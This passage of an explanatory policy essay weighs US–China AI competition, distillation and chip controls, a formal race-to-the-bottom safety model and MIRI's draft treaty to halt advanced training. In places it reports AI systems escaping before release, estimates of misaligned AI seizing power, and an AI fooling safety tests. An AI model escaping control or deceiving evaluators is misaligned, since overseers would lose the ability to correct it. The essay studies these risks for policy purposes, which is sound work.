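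By contrast, Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next model's early training would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. So $S$ can be much smaller than the length of a pause, and the waiting period would fit within Amodei's limit. Even a five-month delay would leave four months of a nine-month lead if Chinese developers weren't delayed.

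If the leaders instead delay releases, they develop models at full speed but wait longer before selling them. Followers then wait longer for new answers to copy, while the leaders lose no time. If the leaders hold each model for an extra six months and followers lose half that time, a nine-month lead grows to 12 months. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay the same or widen.

Delaying releases helps against misuse by keeping dangerous models from the public for longer. But it does little about loss of control inside the leading companies, since a model can escape before its release, as OpenAI's prototype did. A company that keeps a more advanced model in-house also gives thieves more to steal, and followers can still learn from the leaders through theft, gossip or shared suppliers.

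The two approaches could work together. Suppose that the leaders slow their research by six months and also wait an extra six months before releasing each model, and that each delay sets followers back by half as long. The leaders and the followers would both reach the next capability six months late, and the lead would still be nine months. The leaders would lose revenue, although ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies.

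### Limiting chips and copying

The United States can also try to slow Chinese developers directly. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for some overseas data centres that provide Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), some operators already providing it have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. Anthropic and OpenAI have also made distillation harder, for instance by hiding more of their models' reasoning.

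Both measures may already be having an effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because of the new defences against distillation, and that the chip rule could push the release into 2027. It also reported, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major models, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six, but didn't say who had made the estimate.

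Losing rented chips alone probably wouldn't add that much. The Institute for Progress estimates that they provide nearly a quarter of China's computing power and that smuggled chips provide another fifth, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. At 3.25 months per doubling, losing the rented chips would add about 1.3 months to the lag, and losing the smuggled chips as well would bring the total added to just under three months.

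However, the national average may be misleading. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips, but Moonshot, which had the highest-scoring Chinese model in late November, rents most of what it needs. If the leading companies suffer most, the lag could grow by more than the average implies.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on distillation would affect the next few updates to existing models, while limits on computing power would matter more for new flagship models. Neither limit is secure. Anthropic says its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but it expects distillers to get around them. Chinese resellers already offer access to Claude through other countries, and some sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data. Programming skills are especially hard to protect, because customers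 have to see the code a model writes and can test whether it works. Middlemen may also find computing power to rent in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

Cutting off drafting widens the lead, but it also makes followers less dependent on the leaders, so it lowers $f$. Suppose the lead is seven months and $f$ is 0.5. A six-month American slowdown then reduces the lead to four months. If Chinese developers can't draft at all, the lead starts at about 13.5 months and $f$ is zero, so the same slowdown reduces it to 7.5 months. On these figures, cutting off drafting leaves the United States with a larger lead if the slowdown lasts less than 13 months. At 13 months, the lead is half a month either way.

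In the longer run, cutting Chinese companies off from American models might push them to do more original research. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has already banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one reason was that copying Claude could help ByteDance catch up but would almost never put it ahead.

Export controls have much less power over a model once its developer has published it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that they work only if governments apply them at the right points. The controls can restrict the chips a company needs to train a model, or foreign access to a model that runs on American computers, but they can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

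Chip controls still have some effect after a model's weights are published, because the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the set-up Mozilla recommends uses at least 64 specialised chips. Most individuals who download the model therefore can't run it, but a government or a well-funded criminal group can rent the machines.

### How a narrower lead can make developers less careful

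Losing the lead could also increase the danger from AI. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model is the best reason to fear that slowing only the leaders would backfire.

Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of care $s$ between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins. The winner's level of care is the chance that its AI is safe. If the AI isn't safe, every team gets 0. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and $1 - e$ if a rival does, where $e$ is enmity. At $e = 0$ the team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as unsafe AI.

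Suppose two teams know each other's capability and one is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses care $s$, the follower can win only by choosing less than $s - \Delta$. Winning is then worth almost $s - \Delta$ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth $(1 - e)s$. The follower prefers to stay behind as long as $s$ is no more than $\Delta/e$, so the leader chooses

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right).$$

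With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader's care is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, the leader's care falls to a third and the chance of disaster rises to 67%.

More teams can have the same effect by narrowing the lead. If capabilities are spread randomly over some range, the gap between the top two teams averages a third of that range when there are two teams and a sixth when there are five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can increase as teams learn more about one another's capabilities.

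The same payoffs can be used to examine a rule that requires care only from the leader:

| Situation | Winner | Winner's care | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, lead of 0.3 | Leader | 0.5 | 50% |
| Leader slowed without becoming safer, lead of 0.2 | Leader | 0.33 | 67% |
| Rule requires care of 0.6 from the leader, lead of 0.3 | Follower | Just under 0.3 | 70% |
| Rule requires care of 0.9 from the leader, lead of 0.3 | Follower | Just under 0.6 | 40% |

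The modest rule does the most harm because it makes overtaking worthwhile for the follower, which has to cut corners to do so. The strict rule slows the leader so much that the follower can win while being more careful than the leader would have been without a rule. But this result requires a follower that understands the danger. A follower that believes its AI can't go wrong would take no care at all, and in this model disaster would then be certain.

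Whether real followers would behave this way depends partly on drafting, which the model omits because it fixes each team's capability in advance. If Chinese developers lost as much time as American ones, the lead wouldn't shrink and the leader would have no new reason to cut corners. The model also describes a single race whose winner decides everyone's fate. That may fit the first superintelligent system, but it doesn't fit hacking, because attackers can also use the second-best AI system.

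In the model, a leader is safer only because it uses its lead to take more care, so widening the lead while continuing at full speed does not make it safer.

### Whether any lead would feel large enough

Qian, a researcher at GovAI, doubts that American policymakers would ever decide it was time to use the country's lead to slow down. Several people in Washington told Qian that the United States should get further ahead first and would then be more comfortable slowing down. When Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

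Qian thinks the reluctance to slow down comes more from anxiety than from the measured lag. People who accept that Chinese models are months behind point to other Chinese strengths, such as engineers, data and electricity, but most of these would make little difference during a slowdown. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips its laboratories lack. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. If evidence like this doesn't reassure people, a larger lead may not either, and "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down.

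David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, has been among the most prominent opponents of slowing down. In 2025, he thought the United States was "only maybe three to six months ahead" (Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*). 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him putting the lead at "only six to nine months" and concluding that "every month counts". His use of "only" both times somewhat supports Qian. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, he argued that the United States must not slow AI down with excessive regulation (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*).

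Sacks has a point if a few months could decide which country controls a very powerful technology. A slowdown would then have a drawback even if the Americans stayed ahead, and uncertainty about the lag would be a reason for caution. But he treats every month of American delay as a month gained by China, which is true only if $f$ is zero. He also leaves out the danger from the American companies' own systems.

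Lifland objects that the American lead is far too short, because he believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and therefore probably an agreement with China. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and resume as slowly as it safely can if negotiations fail.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, puts the overall chance that AI systems with the wrong goals seize power at around 40%. If Anthropic were in front with a three-month lead and used it to be careful, he would put the chance at perhaps 20%. He expects it to be substantially lower with a lead of two or three years used well for safety, but he gives no figure. These estimates are his personal judgements, not calculations from data.

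Greenblatt also thinks that the United States could use its advantage in computing power to slow down, by using only as much as its rival does to make AI more capable and devoting the rest to safety. He expects this to gain only a moderate amount of time. Once AI does most of the research, progress may be so fast that even a laboratory with a fifth or a tenth of its former computing power would advance quickly. He adds that the leading companies' security is too weak to stop the most capable governments from stealing their models, and a theft could suddenly end a lead of any length.

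## A treaty to halt the most advanced training, signed by only some states

Lifland thinks a long slowdown would probably need an agreement with China, but that agreement would still leave out every other state. That gap most worries people who, like Yudkowsky and Soares, expect that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted a treaty to prevent this.

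In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that the United States and China would found and other states would join later. They accept that partial coverage gains time. They estimate that an American pause would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years.

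They don't think this is enough, because making superintelligence safe could take decades. But they concede that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially.

### What the draft would ban

The draft limits training by the number of operations it takes:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers report their code and data first, use only approved methods, and need permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
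| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model older than the treaty | Banned |

These limits are very strict. The treaty's main limit is 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ at which the American state laws start. DeepSeek's V3 exceeded the treaty's limit about threefold in 2024. People could keep using existing models, but developers couldn't train stronger ones.

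Inspectors would enforce the limits by monitoring chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building open to inspection. Members would have 120 days to find and register theirs. The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, produces better AI chips or helps people train models outside monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, few enough that governments might be able to keep track of many of them.

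The two founding members, China and the United States, would form an Executive Council in which each has a veto. This would make joining more acceptable to them but weaken the inspections. Any member could request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but the council would have to agree unanimously, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. To compensate, the draft relies mainly on both countries continuing to use their own satellites and spies, and on a requirement that all members protect whistleblowers.

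### What happens to states that stay out

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states outside the treaty. Customers in those states could still rent monitored chips in member states, so a hospital there could keep using an existing model over the internet. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could withdraw this access too if necessary.

The draft encourages members to watch for dangerous projects in non-member states. If they find one, they can respond with sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans, and as a last resort with cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities involved. The draft cites two precedents, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

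Only members would have promised not to treat such strikes as aggression. If a state outside the treaty had nuclear weapons, attacking its data centres could start a war far worse than the strikes on Iran, so the threat of a strike is least credible against the outsiders best able to defend themselves.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and probably kept the number of nuclear states down. But India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. If any superintelligence would be fatal, an AI treaty with the same record would fail.

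### How a few states could cover nearly everyone

The treaty would not need every state's signature to restrict developers almost everywhere. Control over chips could extend its reach in five steps:

1. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, so a developer without them can't compete.
2. Very few companies can supply those chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of a machine essential to the process, and two or three companies dominate the high-speed memory.
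3. Members monitor these suppliers and record where each new chip goes.
4. Members find the large groups of chips already on their territory and bring them under inspection.
5. Members stop supplying outsiders, whose existing chips become outdated within a few years.

A state that never signed would then be unable to train a leading model. But Washington and Beijing can't monitor the suppliers without the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which makes much of the memory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could follow the treaty without signing it, as it already does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A coalition of five or six well-chosen members might therefore restrict more developers than a treaty signed by a hundred other states.

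Chips that people already own are harder to control. The table uses the draft's assumptions about how fast H100s can train a model and its judgements about how easily governments could find the chips.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Could governments find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | The treaty doesn't require monitoring |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Difficult |
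| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | About a day | 4 months | Probably |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easily |

If training becomes dangerous only at 10²⁶ operations, a hidden project would need thousands of chips or many years, and intelligence agencies would have a good chance of finding it. If the danger starts just above 10²⁴, a hundred older chips in a warehouse are enough. The number of unregistered chips therefore matters more than their share of the world's supply.

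Developers might also spread training across many small sites. Sixty sites with 16 chips each would have 960 chips, which could pass the treaty's main limit in about 12 days if they worked together efficiently. The draft treats such a network as a single group of chips and bans it, but each site would look legal to an inspector. Ordinary internet connections are too slow for this to work well today, which is why the draft also bans research into better ways of doing it.

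The treaty can't recall model weights that have already been published. Its ban on further training above 10²³ operations limits how much people may alter these models, but 16 unmonitored H100s could reach that limit in about 73 days. Some of the largest models wouldn't easily fit on so few chips. Kimi K3, for example, takes up more than the 1.28 terabytes of high-speed memory that 16 H100s have together, so the user would have to compress the model or run it slowly.

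The larger problem is what a published model can do without further training. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models would not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. This already looks doubtful, since Anthropic now expects to build models that meet its threshold for automated AI research. Once anyone can download such a model, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones. That would require much more intrusive monitoring than the draft proposes.

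### How long a fixed limit would last

Any fixed limit weakens as better methods and data reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needs 10,000 H100s in 2022. If the requirement falls by two-thirds each year, about 1,000 are enough by 2024. Chips also deliver about 30% more operations per dollar each year, which makes a secret project cheaper but doesn't affect a limit counted in operations.

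Estimates differ widely on how fast the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that imply it falls about three- to fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated a yearly fall of 16 to 60 times, using models from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* favours a fall of several times a year, possibly ten or more, but warns that a different statistical assumption could change some estimates almost tenfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models trained with similar amounts of computing power and estimated yearly capability gains of 0.1 to 1.6 points on its scale.

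If a dangerous model needs $C$ operations today, the limit is $L$, and the requirement falls by a factor of $r$ each year, the limit holds for

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/L)}{\ln r} \text{ years.}$$

Nobody knows $C$, so the table shows how long the limit of 10²⁴ would last for three possible values.

| Operations a dangerous model needs today | Falling 3 times a year | Falling 16 times a year | Falling 60 times a year |
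|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 2.1 years | 10 months | 7 months |
| 10²⁶ | 4.2 years | 20 months | 13 months |
| 10²⁷ | 6.3 years | 2.5 years | 20 months |

The limit starts to weaken before the treaty takes effect. If training a dangerous model took 10²⁶ operations when MIRI published the draft in November 2025, the highest estimate implies that 10²⁴ will be enough by around the start of 2027.

That estimate is probably too high for a world that has stopped training stronger models. It measures how quickly developers match capabilities that others have already reached, which they do partly by copying the leaders. A halt would leave them no newer models to copy.

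The treaty's technical staff could lower the limit as methods improve, but they would also have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. If methods become three times as efficient each year, training that requires the equivalent of 16 H100s would need only one H100 after two and a half years, and only an ordinary home computer one or two years later. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governments probably couldn't control AI through computing power if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

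This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research, though they admit that doing so is normally a bad idea. If the danger starts at 10²⁶, a limit of 10²⁴ would last 20 years only if efficiency improved by no more than about 26% a year. The slowest rate in the table is 200% a year.

A cap on training might itself slow these improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes save more computing power the larger the model is, so developers who can't train larger models benefit less from such discoveries.

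However, Epoch AI thinks most of the recent progress may come from better data. The draft's definition of AI methods includes work on data, but inspectors would probably find it harder to distinguish this work from ordinary business.

### Cooperation before an unknown threshold

Even if chip control works, states have to agree to it. They would give up something valuable to avoid a catastrophe without knowing what level of training would cause it. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how people behave in a similar position. The 400 students in the experiment played in groups of ten and weren't told it was about climate change.

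Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips and another €20 that they could only keep or lose. They could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group. In the basic version, everyone lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding.

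In other versions, the students knew only a range for the threshold, the loss or both, and a spinning wheel determined the exact values after they had bought their chips.

| Threshold | Loss per student | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

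Cooperation broke down when students didn't know the threshold, but uncertainty about the size of the loss didn't harm it. Of the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold, 16 bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss. Two groups that knew the threshold also failed, and in each, a single student had bought far fewer chips than promised.

The students' incentives explain the difference. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine students buy 15 chips each, the tenth can avoid losing €15 by spending €6 on 15 chips. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, an extra €1 chip within that range lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, or 20 cents with the 5-cent payment. The whole group gains €2, so it should keep buying, but each student does better by leaving it to the others.

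By the same arithmetic, a €1 chip pays for itself only if the possible thresholds span fewer than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg later tested narrower ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Four groups in ten avoided the loss when the threshold was between 145 and 155, but none did when it was between 140 and 160.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether a warning halfway through a game could help a group reach a threshold for contributions. Its 240 participants, in groups of six, had ten rounds to contribute to a common fund. At first, most groups knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Some of these groups later learned that it was within a narrower range.

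| What groups knew | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 halfway | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 halfway | 70% |

The precise warning seems to have helped, but with only ten groups in each condition, the improvement could be due to chance. Even after that warning, only 20% of groups contributed the $132 needed to be completely safe.

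AI is much more like the conditions in which groups failed. The values of $C$ in the earlier table span a factor of a hundred, while a factor of two was enough to make every group fail in the 2012 experiment. Governments also can't say how likely each value is, and *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that cooperation suffered especially when players didn't know the odds.

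A treaty would replace the unknown threshold with a known legal limit, but agreeing on a number isn't enough. Students who didn't know the threshold proposed a group target of about 166 chips on average and pledged nearly that many. They then bought fewer than half of the chips they had pledged. They couldn't check one another's purchases before paying or punish anyone who broke a pledge. The draft treaty provides for both checks and penalties.

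Barrett and Dannenberg recommend trade restrictions on countries that don't take part, like those in the Montreal Protocol. In their game, if nine students buy all 20 of their chips, the tenth gains about €7 on average by buying none. A penalty larger than €7 would make the tenth student better off buying the chips.

Refusing to sell AI chips to outsiders works the same way. It would hurt most states that want to use AI, but it wouldn't deter a government that has its own chips and expects to control whatever it builds. The experiments may also understate the difficulty for AI, because in them a generous student could make up for a selfish one. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, restraint by other states can't compensate for one state that builds it.

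### Whether weaker rules help or hinder a halt

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist yet. People who want a halt therefore disagree about whether to support weaker rules in the meantime. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, written by a supporter of a global ban, argues that such rules would probably do little directly against a superintelligent system. Required safety tests might catch a serious problem, but an AI clever enough to kill everyone could also fool them.

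The essay's stronger argument for weak rules is that they prepare for strict ones. Governments can't stop dangerous training until they know who is able to do it, so they need a way to monitor developers or chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its treaty also recommends starting small. The United States and China would first track chips within their own borders and promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then notify each other of large training runs and test ways to check compliance before agreeing on binding limits.

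This plan suggests one reason to make companies announce large training runs even if nothing restricts those runs. Officials would learn to collect and check the reports that a treaty would later depend on. The essay expresses puzzlement about what governments would gain from such a rule.

Weak rules could also reveal warning signs. The author expects published safety tests and whistleblower protection to make frightening behaviour more visible, but has less faith in incident reports, because there may be no incident until it is too late. The 2026 break-ins were incidents that did become public, and they led to pauses of a few weeks and a voluntary accord, far short of a halt. One possible reason, suggested by the experiments with warnings, is that the break-ins showed that leading developers' agents could be dangerous without showing how close anyone was to superintelligence.

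One argument against weak rules is that campaigners who spend their time on a modest bill aren't spending it on a stronger one. People may also wonder why someone who wants a global halt is asking for transparency reports, and politicians may decide that the problem is solved. Endorsing a law such as California's SB 53 arguably does little harm, because it doesn't compete with a stronger bill. That reasoning wouldn't apply to the Obernolte–Trahan draft bill, which would rule out stricter state laws for three years.

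Export controls divide people who want a halt in a different way. The author calls them the closest thing to a "free win" because they slow other countries and have few opponents. A commenter replies that they make countries less willing to cooperate. This is a serious objection for MIRI's treaty, which can't begin without China. Tracking large groups of chips everywhere, including in the United States, would build much of the same monitoring capacity without singling out China.

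If governments adopt weak rules first, the harm from delaying the treaty depends partly on how fast the computing limit erodes. If a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ operations today and the requirement falls threefold a year, a two-year delay uses up nearly half of the 4.2 years that the limit would last. If the requirement falls 60-fold a year, the limit stops working before the two years are over. But weak rules cause this delay only if governments would otherwise have signed the treaty sooner. If they wouldn't have, the weak rules would at least leave officials with better records of who owns the chips.
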